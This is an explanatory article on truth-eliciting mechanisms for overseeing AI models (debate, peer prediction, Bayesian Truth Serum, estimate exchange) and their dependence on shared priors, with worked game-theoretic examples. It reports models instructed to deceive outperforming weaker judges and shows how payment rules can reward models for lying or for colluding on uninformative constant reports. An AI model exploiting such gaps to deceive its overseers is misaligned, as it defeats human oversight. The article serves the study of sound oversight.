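# Do AI debate and truth-eliciting mechanisms need shared priors?

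## What is a common prior, and where do truth-telling mechanisms assume one?

A common prior is a single probability distribution that all parties start from, so their beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. Much of the economic theory of private information assumes one, and researchers have carried this assumption into proposals for overseeing AI systems. The proposals discussed here are truth-telling mechanisms, which are rules for questioning AI models and rewarding their answers when the overseer cannot check them. Some have two models argue against each other. Others reward a model according to how well its answer predicts another model's answer, or have models exchange estimates until they agree.

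Developers train and test language models by having a person or another model mark the answers. A model that is more capable than its marker can exploit the marker's mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) had language models of 0.135 to 7 billion parameters grade answers from other models, some of which were instructed to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's grades separated honest from deceptive answers worse than random guessing would. An overseer who cannot mark answers reliably needs a rule that rewards honesty even if nobody ever marks the answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 mechanisms for this problem and finds only sparse and weak evidence that they make people more truthful. The case for these mechanisms rests mostly on theorems,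 so it depends on the assumptions of those theorems.

### Two models and a proof

Suppose an overseer asks two models, A and B, whether a long mathematical proof that she can't follow is valid. Before reading it, each model has a prior probability of 0.5 that the proof is valid. Each model then reads the proof and forms an impression, "valid" or "flawed", which is its signal. Both models assume that each impression has an 80% chance of being right and that errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a model whose impression is "valid" has a posterior probability of 0.8 that the proof is valid.

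The prior covers the models' impressions as well as the proof's validity. It gives probability 0.34 to both models finding the proof valid, 0.34 to both finding it flawed, and 0.16 to each of the two cases where they disagree. A model needs these probabilities to predict the other's impression. If A's impression is "valid", it assigns probability 0.34/0.50, or 0.68, to B's being "valid" too.

If the overseer were eventually going to learn the truth about the proof, it could use a proper scoring rule. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) writes S(p, r) for the payment to a forecast p when the result is r, and calls the rule proper if forecasters maximize their expected payment, by their own beliefs, when they report those beliefs. For example, the quadratic rule pays 2p_r − p·p − 1, where p_r is the probability given to what happened and p·p is the sum of the squared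 probabilities. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to one of two results expects −0.32 if it reports 0.8, −0.40 if it claims certainty in that result and −0.50 if it reports 0.5. The model doesn't need any beliefs about the other model. Lehmann points out that the rule works even when a check is unlikely, provided its probability is above zero. With no check at all, the overseer can't compute the payment because it doesn't know r.

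She can still compare A's report with B's. In the simplest scheme, she asks each model for its impression and pays each 1 if the two reports match. If B reports its impression, A expects 0.68 from reporting its own and 0.32 from reporting the opposite, and the same holds for B if A is honest. Truth-telling by both is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that each model's strategy maximizes its expected payment, given its own beliefs and the other's strategy. A mechanism is incentive compatible when truthful reporting is such an equilibrium. This property is weaker than a scoring rule's, because A now gains from honesty only if B is honest too. It is also an equilibrium for both models to report "valid" for every proof, which pays each of them 1 every time.

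If both models start from a prior of 9/10 instead of 1/2, a model that finds a flaw does better by lying, even though the payment rule, the models' accuracy and everything else stay the same. After finding the flaw, it still gives the proof a 0.69 chance of being valid, and it expects the other model to report "valid" with probability 0.62. Lehmann illustrates the same fault with a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx". A mechanism that fixes this fault has to account for the prior somehow, which is easiest when everyone shares the same one.

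### Harsanyi's device

The calculations above assumed that each model knows how the other reasons. Without that assumption, they run into a regress. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, described it using two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

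Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery. He gathered everything private about a player (costs, resources, information) into what he called the player's type. The analyst then imagines that chance draws a type for every player from one "basic probability distribution", which all the players know, and shows each player only their own. Each player's belief about the rest follows by conditioning on that type. In the notation of *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025), where π is the common prior, t the list of all types and θ the unknown facts that affect payoffs, player i's belief is

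π(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) = π(t, θ) / π(tᵢ).

Beliefs about others' beliefs are also derived from the same distribution. In the proof example, the types are the two impressions, and the formula gives the 0.68 above.

A common prior turns a game with hidden information into an ordinary game that opens with a chance move, so the standard theory of equilibrium applies. *Data as Commodity* (2025) notes that this requires every difference in belief to come from a difference in information, and none from a different model of the world. That paper models a market for data and does not assume a common prior, because under one the worst-informed players would expect the better-informed ones to exploit them. Harsanyi called beliefs "consistent" when one distribution generates them all. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) advised analysts to use a consistent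 model unless they had special reasons not to, and extended his theory to inconsistent games for those cases. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists had accepted personal tastes so much more readily than personal probabilities. Whether rational agents ought to share a prior remains in dispute.

*Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, tests whether a set of beliefs is consistent by checking whether a system of equations has a solution. In the first version of the proof example, each model puts the odds that the other agrees at 17 to 8, both after "valid" and after "flawed". Joint probabilities in the proportions 17, 8, 8 and 17 match all four beliefs, so a common prior exists. If B instead put the odds at 9 to 1 after "valid" and the other three beliefs stayed the same, no joint distribution would fit, because those three already force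 B's odds to be 17 to 8.

*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) shows that equilibria exist in games without a common prior, under a technical condition on players' beliefs. Designers of truth-telling mechanisms must also show that honesty is one of the equilibria. To do that, they must specify what an honest agent expects its honest peers to report, and they can derive that expectation from a common prior.

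### Four things that "shared prior" can mean

The phrase covers four assumptions, which proofs often make together:

- Sameness: the agents hold the same prior.
- Mutual knowledge: they know that they do, and know that the others know it.
- Designer's knowledge: whoever sets the payments knows the prior too.
- Calibration: the prior matches the real frequencies.

A and B have different priors if A starts at 2/3 and B at 1/3, even if each model knows the other's figure and the overseer knows both. At most one of the figures can match the real frequencies. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) uses the same probabilities for an asset worth either 1 or 2. The owner gives the low value probability 2/3 and so expects 4/3, while the buyer gives it 1/3 and expects 5/3. Both expect to gain from a trade at 3/2, and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that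 the other knows it, and so on. If traders care only about expected value and have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that both expect to gain from a trade.

Honest reporting can fail even when the models share a prior, if they lack mutual knowledge of it. Suppose both models start at 1/2, half of all such proofs are valid, and the overseer knows all this. But A wrongly believes that B starts at 9/10 and expects A to be honest. If B did have those beliefs, it would report "valid" even after finding a flaw, for the reason worked out above. Under the matching scheme, A's best report is therefore also "valid", whatever it has found.

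Dropping the common prior is almost the same as dropping common knowledge. Suppose there are four equally likely states, two with a valid proof (v1 and v2) and two with a flawed one (f1 and f2). A learns only whether the state is f2, and B only whether it is v2. In state v1, A is left with v1, v2 and f1, and so gives validity 2/3; B is left with v1, f1 and f2, and gives it 1/3. These are the beliefs of the pair with different priors, but here both models have the same prior. They are uncertain about each other's beliefs, since A cannot rule out v2, in which B would know the proof is valid. By adding more copies of each state, Lipman pushes that uncertainty up to any chosen level of "A knows that B knows that A knows", though he can never remove it. He proves that this works for every finite model in which the agents' priors rule out the same events.

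The models can share an accurate prior that the designer doesn't know. Suppose both models start with a 9/10 probability that a proof is valid, each knows that the other does, and nine in ten proofs in the collection it came from really are valid. If the overseer has never seen that collection, she cannot work out what one model's report of "flawed" implies about the other model's report.

Models can share a prior and still be miscalibrated. This happens if they all start with a probability of 9/10 that a proof is valid, and they and the overseer know this, but only half of the proofs are valid. The incentive calculations don't change, because each model works out its expected payment from its own probabilities. Lipman leaves a related condition, "nondelusion", out of his definition of a common prior because it concerns how beliefs relate to the world rather than to one another. Harsanyi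 likewise distinguished subjective probabilities, which show in an agent's choices, from objective ones, which are long-run frequencies. Formal models easily blur the two. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (2019) observes that a common prior in such models can determine both the true distribution of the data and how agents learn from the data.

### Debate, peer prediction and the exchange of estimates

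In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. For the proof, A might argue that it is valid and B that it is flawed. B would point to a particular line, A would defend it, and the judge would have to assess only that line. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to attack, so that honest arguments win. Theorists have mostly analysed debate with complexity theory, which describes the parties by how much each can compute, and they usually don't state any of the four assumptions when they work in those terms. The analysis can still involve an unstated prior, because a debater picks its arguments by what it expects the opponent to know and the judge to accept. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), asks as an open question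 under what assumptions debate fails once the models choose strategically what to reveal.

Peer prediction also compares reports, but it doesn't reward agents simply for matching. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), an agent reports only its signal. The mechanism converts that report into a forecast of another agent's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. With the prior of 9/10, a report of "flawed" implies a 0.62 probability that the other model will say "valid", and a report of "valid" implies 0.78. A model that found a flaw believes the probability is 0.62, so it now does best to say "flawed". Because the mechanism needs the prior to convert reports into forecasts, the original method assumes that the agents have the same prior, that they know they share it, and that the designer knows it too. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction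 without a Common Prior*, call this dependence a significant obstacle to using the method.

Later designs in the family require less of the designer. Prelec (2004) introduced the Bayesian Truth Serum in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. It also asks respondents to predict how others will answer, and it gives high scores to answers that turn out more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Witkowski and Parkes (2012) explain in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* that the agents must still share a prior, but the mechanism doesn't need that prior as an input. In the version by Qiu and colleagues for language models, a separate model, the expert, supplies the probabilities. Their basic theorem assumes that all participants and experts share one prior, which the scoring algorithm doesn't use. They call that shared prior unrealistic because developers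 may train models on different data, and they later relax the assumption. None of these results requires calibration.

In the third family, agents announce estimates in turn, and each revises its own after hearing the other's. The classic result behind these schemes is Aumann's theorem that agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree. Suppose A and B both start from 1/2, and A finds a proof valid while B finds it flawed. A announces 0.8. B infers from that number that A found the proof valid, combines this with its own finding, and announces 0.5. A does the same with B's announcement and also arrives at 0.5. B's inference requires that the two share a prior and know that they do, because an A that had started from 16/17 and found a flaw would also have announced 0.8. The designer does not need to know the prior. The agents can agree without being calibrated, but the quality of the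 estimate they agree on depends on their calibration.

Even a common prior does not guarantee honesty in these exchanges when an agent speaks more than once. Ban describes an expert and the public forecasting a quantity x, which is revealed on Wednesday. Every signal is x plus or minus the same unknown error, with equal probability, so anyone who sees two different signals can compute x exactly. The expert receives a signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public receives one on Monday. If the expert speaks on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing x on Monday. If the expert stays silent, the expert has a 75% chance of being the one to announce x on Tuesday. Under the logarithmic scoring rule and nearly every other, silence or deception on Sunday gives the expert a higher expected score than honesty.

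### Truthful reports and true ones

All these guarantees concern whether an agent says what it has seen or what it believes. Qiu and colleagues give every participant a "personal answer" and call the participant honest when its report equals that answer, whether or not the answer is correct. If A and B both overlook a step that divides by zero and report "valid", their reports are honest but wrong. A model can also give the correct verdict dishonestly, for example if it wrongly thinks it has found a flaw but says "valid" to match its peer.

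Whether an answer is truthful also depends on whether the model is asked for its impression or its best guess. With a prior of 9/10 that a proof is valid, a model that finds a flaw still assigns the proof a better than even chance of being valid. Answering "valid" then misreports its impression, even though it is the model's best guess.

How closely peer prediction scores track accuracy varies by subject. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology and 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

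## What breaks in peer prediction when priors differ, and how close is close enough?

In the original peer-prediction mechanism, the designer calculates every payment from the agents' prior. If an agent starts from a different prior, the payments can reward it for lying, even when it expects everyone else to be honest. The size of the difference needed for this depends on the payment rule and on how rare the signal is. The payments can also reward lying when the priors agree, if an agent has doubts about its peer.

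### From a report to a payment

Miller and colleagues designed their mechanism with product ratings in mind. A product has a fixed quality that nobody sees directly, and each rater receives a noisy signal of it. The mechanism uses the prior to turn a rater's reported signal into a forecast of another rater's report, and pays her according to the forecast's score.

If a rater shares the mechanism's prior and expects the other rater to be honest, the mechanism turns her honest report into the forecast she would have made herself, and any other report into one she considers worse. The proof requires different signals to lead to different forecasts, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. This condition fails only by coincidence.

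Suppose that an item is good with probability 0.5, and that an agent's signal is "high" with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.3 if it is bad. A "high" then occurs with probability 0.55. After seeing one, an agent gives the item a probability of 0.40/0.55, or 0.727, of being good. It therefore expects its peer to see "high" with probability 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 0.664. After "low", the item is good with probability 0.222, and the forecast of a peer's "high" is 0.411. (These numbers, and the later calculations that use them, are illustrations and do not come from the literature.)

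The payment here is the quadratic score in its simplest form, a fine equal to the squared error of the forecast. If the forecast gives "high" probability q, the agent pays (1 − q)² when the peer reports "high" and q² when the peer reports "low". This is half the quadratic rule given earlier, and rescaling a scoring rule doesn't change which report is best.

| Agent's report | Forecast of a peer's "high" | Fine if the peer reports "high" | Fine if the peer reports "low" |
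|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | 0.664 | 0.113 | 0.440 |
| "low" | 0.411 | 0.347 | 0.169 |

An agent that has seen "low" expects a fine of 0.242 for reporting "low" and 0.306 for reporting "high". The difference, 0.064, is its truth margin, and an agent that has seen "high" has the same margin. Miller and colleagues' example uses slightly different probabilities and the logarithmic rule. Its margin is similar, with an expected score of −0.69 for honesty and −0.75 for lying.

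More generally, an agent that believes its peer will report "high" with probability p expects a fine of p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where q is the forecast set by the agent's own report. Only the second term depends on that report, so the agent prefers the forecast closer to p. It reports "high" when p is above 0.537, the midpoint between the two forecasts, 0.411 and 0.664.

### Agents that start from a different prior

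Now suppose an agent's prior for "good" is 0.9, while the mechanism still assumes 0.5. After seeing "low", the agent believes the item is good with probability 0.72 and that its peer will report "high" with probability 0.66, which is almost exactly what the mechanism forecasts after a report of "high". The agent expects a fine of 0.286 if it reports honestly and 0.224 if it lies, so it reports "high". It also reports "high" after seeing "high", so its reports carry no information about the item.

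A smaller disagreement does not prevent honest reporting. An agent with a prior of 0.7 that sees "low" thinks its peer will say "high" with probability 0.5. That is closer to 0.411, the mechanism's forecast after a "low" report, than to 0.664, its forecast after a "high" report, so the agent still reports "low". Agents report honestly for all priors from about 0.25 to 0.76. Above that range they say "high" after seeing "low", and below it they say "low" after seeing "high".

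Agents can also disagree about how signals arise, which is part of the prior. Suppose an agent accepts that half of all items are good, but thinks that a bad item produces "high" with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. After seeing "low", it expects its peer to report "high" with probability 0.543, which is just past the midpoint, so it lies. Other private knowledge has the same effect. Miller and colleagues describe a reviewer on a grant panel who recognises the other reviewers' names and concludes that 70% of them are economists, which the organiser doesn't know. She can predict their reports better than the mechanism can, so she may distort her own report to pull the mechanism's forecast towards hers.

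In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) consider the method's main weakness to be its requirement that agents start from the same beliefs and revise them identically, so that everyone who sees the same signal ends up with the same posterior. They say they know of no scenario where identical updating is a reasonable assumption, although they have found many where agents plausibly share a prior.

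A payment rule that uses only the reported signals can't be truthful for every prior. An agent with a prior of 0.903 that sees "low" assigns probability 0.664 to a "high" from its peer, and so does an agent with a prior of 0.5 that sees "high". Both expect the same payment from each report, so any rule that makes one of them honest makes the other lie. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) builds on a general version of this result, which is that no mechanism that collects only signals from agents answering a single question is truthful under every common prior. The designer must either know something about the prior or ask for more than the signal.

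### A formula for the tolerance

How much the designer must know follows from the payments. For some signal and some lie, let D be the payment for the truth minus the payment for the lie. D depends on what the peer reports. Its average under the mechanism's posterior is the truth margin g, and W is the gap between its largest and smallest values. Now let the agent's posterior lie within total variation distance t of the mechanism's. In the worst case, the agent moves a probability of t from the peer report where D is largest to the one where D is smallest. That lowers the average of D by tW, so the agent still prefers the truth as long as

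t < g / W.

If there are several possible lies, the one with the smallest ratio sets the limit. In the item example, an agent that has seen "high" gains 0.234 by reporting honestly if the peer reports "high" and loses 0.271 if the peer reports "low". So W is 0.505, and the tolerance is 0.064/0.505 = 0.126, which is half the distance between the two forecasts.

The formula limits the disagreement between posteriors, but we can turn it into a limit on priors by treating each prior as a joint distribution over the agent's signal and the peer's. If two priors are a distance d apart, then after a signal x with probability P(x), the posteriors can be up to d/P(x) apart, because conditioning on x divides the joint probabilities by P(x). Honesty is therefore safe as long as the priors are within (g/W) × P(x) of each other.

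In the example, the safe distance after a "low" signal, which has probability 0.45, is 0.057. An agent would reach that limit by moving 0.057 of probability from "both signals are low" to "mine is low and my peer's is high". Most disagreements are less damaging. An agent that differs from the mechanism only over the share of good items will still report honestly until the joint distributions are 0.143 apart.

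When signals are rare, priors must be much closer. Suppose the mechanism assumes that 10 items in 1,000 are faulty, and that a faulty item gives "low" with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.01. Its forecast of another "low" is 0.434 after "low" and 0.011 after "high", so the two forecasts are further apart than in the first example. But an agent that believes only 3 items in 1,000 are faulty gives another "low" a probability of 0.20 after seeing one. This is below the midpoint of the two forecasts, 0.222, so the agent reports "high" instead, even though the priors differ by only 0.007. An overseer who wants to hear about rare faults therefore needs a far better estimate of the prior than one who asks about evenly split questions.

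### Paying for more tolerance

If an agent cares only about the payments, scaling them up doesn't raise the tolerance, because g and W grow by the same factor. Larger payments do help when the agent has something else to gain from lying, such as a bribe. If that gain is Δ and the designer multiplies all payments by α, the tolerance is g/W − Δ/(αW). In the item example with Δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.027 at the original payments, 0.077 at twice those payments and 0.116 at ten times. As α grows, it approaches g/W = 0.126 from below.

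In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings use linear programming to find the cheapest payments that keep honesty optimal when lying brings an outside gain of 0.05. In their example, the product is good with probability 0.8, and buyers see "high" with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The cheapest scheme pays 0.083 when both buyers report "high", 0.15 when both report "low" and nothing when they differ.

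Then they consider a buyer whose prior is 0.82 instead of 0.80. After a bad experience, that buyer expects 0.082 from honesty and 0.087 from lying. The scheme breaks so easily because minimising its cost leaves a buyer who has seen "low" almost indifferent between telling the truth and lying, even with the assumed prior.

Their remedy is to require that honesty stay optimal for a range of beliefs. In one version, the agents' prior for each type of product may differ from the designer's by up to a fixed amount. In the other, the agent's posterior may lie anywhere within Euclidean distance ε of the assumed one, so in the worst case the expected advantage of honesty falls by ε times the Euclidean length of the list of payment differences. What remains must still exceed the outside gain. A computer can find the cheapest payments that satisfy this condition in polynomial time.

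Jurca and Faltings tested both versions on 2,000 randomly generated problems. In the first, tolerating priors within 10% of the designer's raised the average cost about tenfold. They point out that the constraints in that version are stricter than necessary, so the true increase may be smaller.

No budget can raise the tolerance above a limit set by the signals. Frongillo and Witkowski explain this limit in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms* by treating every possible belief about the peer's report as a point in space. A payment rule divides this space into cells, one for each report, and each cell contains the beliefs under which its report pays best.

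Frongillo and Witkowski prove that mechanisms which collect only signals correspond to divisions of the space of beliefs called power diagrams. Each report x has a centre v and a weight w, and a belief u falls in the cell of the report with the smallest value of ‖u − v‖² − w. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) attributes this form of the definition to them. A mechanism is truthful if the posterior after each signal falls in the cell of the matching report, so an agent can disagree with the designer and still report truthfully as long as its posteriors stay in those cells. Frongillo and Witkowski use this result to construct mechanisms that keep the borders between cells as far as possible from the designer's posteriors, under a definition of robustness that includes Jurca and Faltings's as a special case.

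With two signals, the space is a line from 0 to 1 with a single border. In the item example, the quadratic rule puts the border at 0.537, halfway between the two posteriors, and the logarithmic rule puts it at 0.539. With more signals, the quadratic rule still puts each border halfway between two posteriors, so each posterior can move up to half the distance to its nearest neighbour before crossing a border. No rule can guarantee every agent more than half the distance between the two closest posteriors, because the border must lie between them. Agents can therefore disagree widely only if their signals strongly change what they expect of one another.

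Radanovic and Faltings draw a similar diagram for another scheme, which pays an agent only when its report matches its peer's and pays more for matches on uncommon answers. The designer guesses the frequency R of "high" reports, then pays 1/R for a match on "high" and 1/(1 − R) for a match on "low". If R is too low, every rational agent reports "high", and if it is too high, they all report "low". Agents are honest when R falls between these extremes. In the item example, the honest range runs from 0.411 to 0.664, which are again the two posteriors, so the designer can miss the correct value of 0.55 by more than 0.1 in either direction.

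### Finding out the prior

Miller and colleagues propose that the designer estimate the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes object that if people rated honestly without incentives, the designer didn't need a mechanism, and if they didn't rate honestly, the designer can't learn the correct prior from their ratings.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a possible way out of the circle, in which the designer learns the agents' beliefs while the mechanism is running. At each stage, the payments make honesty optimal for every belief in a set that the agents might hold. As evidence accumulates, the set shrinks and the payments fall. The paper proves that agents report truthfully with high probability throughout, and that regret, the total loss from not knowing the beliefs in advance, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It also proves that no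 truthful adaptive mechanism can do better in the long run. The method still requires the initial set to contain the agents' actual beliefs.

The designer could also ask the agents for their priors, as Miller and colleagues suggest for cases where an agent's beliefs may differ from the mechanism's. Jurca and Faltings show how an agent with an outside reason to lie can exploit this. Their buyer with the prior of 0.82 has seen "low", but declares a prior of 0.11 and reports "high". Those two lies together imply nearly the same posterior for the product as the truth does, but for a prior of 0.11 the mechanism pays 0.279 for a match on "high". The buyer expects 0.176 from lying about both, including the outside gain, and 0.088 from telling the truth about both. Asking for the prior before the buyer has seen the product prevents this manipulation, and some later mechanisms rely on that order.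 Jurca and Faltings consider it impractical for online shops, because an intermediary would have to delay the purchase.

All these calculations assume that an agent's signal is as simple as its report, but an agent often has more information than it can report. A model can be more or less confident in a proof, for example, even if the overseer only asks whether the proof is valid. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) study agents whose signals are real numbers and who must report "high" or "low". An agent would naturally report "high" when its signal is above some threshold. For several well-known mechanisms, they find that most equilibria from the two-signal model no longer exist.

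The reason is that two agents whose signals fall just above and just below the threshold have almost the same beliefs about their peers, yet must prefer different reports. This is possible only if an agent exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two reports. In the formula above, g shrinks to zero there, and so does the tolerance. A slight difference in priors will then always change some reports, although only those of agents close to the threshold. Miller and colleagues had already shown how to elicit such coarse reports when there are two types of product, and left open whether it is possible with more. Frongillo and colleagues construct a mechanism that supports more stable thresholds, which gives the designer some choice over which threshold agents use.

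### Doubts about the peer

An agent can share the mechanism's prior exactly and still doubt its peer. Suppose it assigns probability s to the peer saying "high" whatever it sees, as a peer with a prior of 0.9 would. After seeing "low", the agent then expects the peer to say "high" with probability s + (1 − s) × 0.411. This exceeds 0.537 once s exceeds 0.214, so a suspicion of about 21% gives the agent a reason to lie. Similarly, if A thinks it more than 21% likely that B has such a suspicion about A, then A has reason to say "high" regardless, because it expects B to do so. The same reasoning applies to A's beliefs about B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and so on.

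Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how far such chains of doubt can reach. Two players gain from switching to a new action only if both switch and the state of the world is favourable. A player who switches alone loses more than a joint switch could have gained. Player 1 learns the state. If it is favourable, her computer sends player 2 a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. If player 1 doesn't switch when the state is unfavourable, then in equilibrium neither player ever switches, however many messages get through. Player 2 doesn't switch if he receives no message, because he doubts that player 1 will. A player whose last message got no answer thinks it more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was, so the same doubt stops the players from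 switching at every later stage.

The same structure can break peer prediction. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has bribed B to say "low" whatever it sees. If nobody has, B's computer sends A a message to confirm this, A's computer acknowledges it, and so on as before, with each message having a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. When A receives no message, it thinks B has been bribed with probability 0.91, so it reports "low" even if it has seen "high". If B has not been bribed but its first message got no reply, it thinks there is a slightly more than 1/2 chance that A never received the message and will say "low". In the item example, "low" is the better report whenever the agent thinks the probability that its peer will say "low" is above 1 − 0.537, or 0.463, so B says "low" too. The same reasoning applies to A when its first confirmation got no reply, and to every later stage. Both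 agents therefore always say "low", even if they have exchanged 20 messages confirming that B has not been bribed.

Not every gap in common knowledge has this effect. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, replaced "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is a common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does too, and so on indefinitely. They showed that when p is close to 1, play under common p-belief is close to play under common knowledge.

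In the item example, p doesn't have to be very close to 1. By the tolerance formula, an agent can assign a probability of up to 12.6% to its peer not being honest, whatever the peer does instead, so a common belief of 88% is enough for honesty to be an equilibrium. An overseer could create that common belief by announcing once to both agents that B has taken no bribe, even if each agent had a 5% chance of missing the announcement. An agent that heard it would be 95% sure that its peer had heard it too, and would know that such a peer reasons in the same way. A long series of private confirmations can't create this common belief, because the last sender always thinks it more likely than not that its message never arrived.

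Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, asked which equilibria survive every departure from common knowledge that has a small enough probability under the players' common prior. They proved that a two-player equilibrium survives if, for some p below 1/2, each player's equilibrium action is best whenever that player believes the other will play their equilibrium action with probability at least p. In the item example, the equilibrium in which both agents always report "low" meets this condition with p = 0.463.

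Honest reporting can't meet this condition in any mechanism that compares one "high" or "low" report with another. Suppose an agent thinks its peer is equally likely to be honest or to always say "high". Even after seeing "low", the agent thinks the peer will say "high" with probability above 1/2, so honesty requires a cut-off above 1/2. If the agent instead thinks its peer is equally likely to be honest or to always say "low", then even after seeing "high" it puts that probability below 1/2. Honesty then requires a cut-off below 1/2, so no single cut-off works for both beliefs.

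Agents may also settle on a constant report because it pays better. In the item example, the expected fine is 0.232 if both agents are honest, 0.169 if both always say "low" and 0.113 if both always say "high". Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, find that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction. When there are only two possible signals, they show how to choose the scoring rule and slightly modify the mechanism so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, but the designer still has to know the prior.

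They also describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which the mechanism used the complete, correct prior. Participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments, which shows that a correct prior isn't enough to make people honest. But nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium, and the task took little effort, so the result is weaker evidence about cases where agents need an incentive to work.

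### Bets on correlated beliefs

Miller and colleagues trace their idea to Crémer and McLean, among other economists who had used correlated information to make people reveal what they know. In papers from 1985 and 1988, Crémer and McLean studied a seller who doesn't know how much each buyer would pay. If the buyers' values are correlated, a buyer's value affects what that buyer expects rivals to report. The seller can then attach to each price a side bet on a rival's report. The bet is fair for a buyer who reports honestly, but one who doesn't loses heavily on average. Under general conditions, this lets the seller learn every buyer's value and keep the entire gain from trade.

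The probabilities from the item example can illustrate such a bet if "high" and "low" now stand for a buyer's own value. A buyer with a high value would like to report a low one to get a lower price, so the seller attaches a bet to the report "low". Under this bet, the buyer loses 2.33 if the rival reports "high" and wins 1.63 if the rival reports "low". A buyer with a low value puts the probability that the rival reports "high" at 0.411 and expects to break even. A buyer with a high value puts it at 0.664 and expects to lose 1.

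The seller has to know these probabilities precisely. If a low-value buyer thinks the probability of the rival's "high" is 0.46, not the seller's 0.411, it expects to lose about 0.19 on a bet that the seller considers fair. The seller has left the buyer no other gain to offset this loss, so the buyer refuses to take part. Miller and colleagues' mechanism is safer in this respect because the designer can add a constant to every payment, which keeps agents willing to take part without affecting their reports.

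The problem grows as the correlation weakens, because the stakes are inversely proportional to the gap between the two beliefs. If the high-value buyer's belief is 0.52 and the low-value buyer's is 0.48, the bet must have the buyer lose 13 or win 12 to deter as strongly. A low-value buyer whose belief is 0.53 instead of 0.48 then expects to lose 1.25 on the supposedly fair bet. A high-value buyer whose belief is 0.47 instead of 0.52 expects to gain 0.25 from the bet that should have deterred it. In theory, any correlation is enough for the seller, but the weaker it is, the smaller the error in the prior that makes the scheme fail.

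Ollár and Penta study designs that need less than this. They assume the designer knows only some restrictions on agents' beliefs, ranging from none to a full common prior. For any such restrictions, they characterise which mechanisms are incentive compatible. They also extend the idea of correlated information to this setting, requiring only that agents' beliefs vary with their private information.

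## Which truth-telling mechanisms work without a shared prior, and what do they require instead?

The original peer-prediction mechanism works only if the agents share a prior and the designer knows it. Some later mechanisms don't require the designer to know the prior, and others don't require a shared prior either. Each requires something else instead, such as a larger group, a second question or a batch of similar tasks.

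### A shared prior that the designer doesn't know

Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum asks respondents for their own answer and for a forecast of how the whole group will answer. Zhang (2013), in *Beyond the Bayesian Truth Serum*, writes the score of a respondent who gives answer k as

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of the group that gave answer j, yⱼ is the respondent's forecast of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of it, and α is a positive weight. The first term, the information score, is positive when the respondent's answer is more common than the group forecast. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

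Honest respondents expect a good information score. Someone who has seen "high" takes that as evidence that "high" is common, and so expects people who saw "low" to forecast too few "high" answers. In the item example from the last section, half of all items are good, and an agent sees "high" with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Agents that saw "high" forecast that 66% of the group will report "high", and agents that saw "low" forecast 41%.

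In a large honest group, 80% of reports on a good item are "high" and the mean forecast is 60%, so "high" scores 0.28 and "low" scores −0.63. For a bad item, "high" scores −0.46 and "low" scores 0.34. An agent that saw "low" thinks the item is bad with probability 0.78, so it expects 0.12 from reporting "low" and −0.29 from reporting "high". The designer can compute these scores from the reports alone.

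In a small group, an agent's own report changes the share of reports that each answer gets. With three respondents, a single "low" makes up a third of the reports. An agent that saw "high" expects an information score of 0.20 for saying so and 0.28 for saying "low", even if everyone else is honest. With α = 1, the prediction score doesn't make up the difference, so the agent lies. Zhang points out that the group size needed for honesty depends on the prior. A designer who doesn't know the prior therefore can't tell whether the group is large enough.

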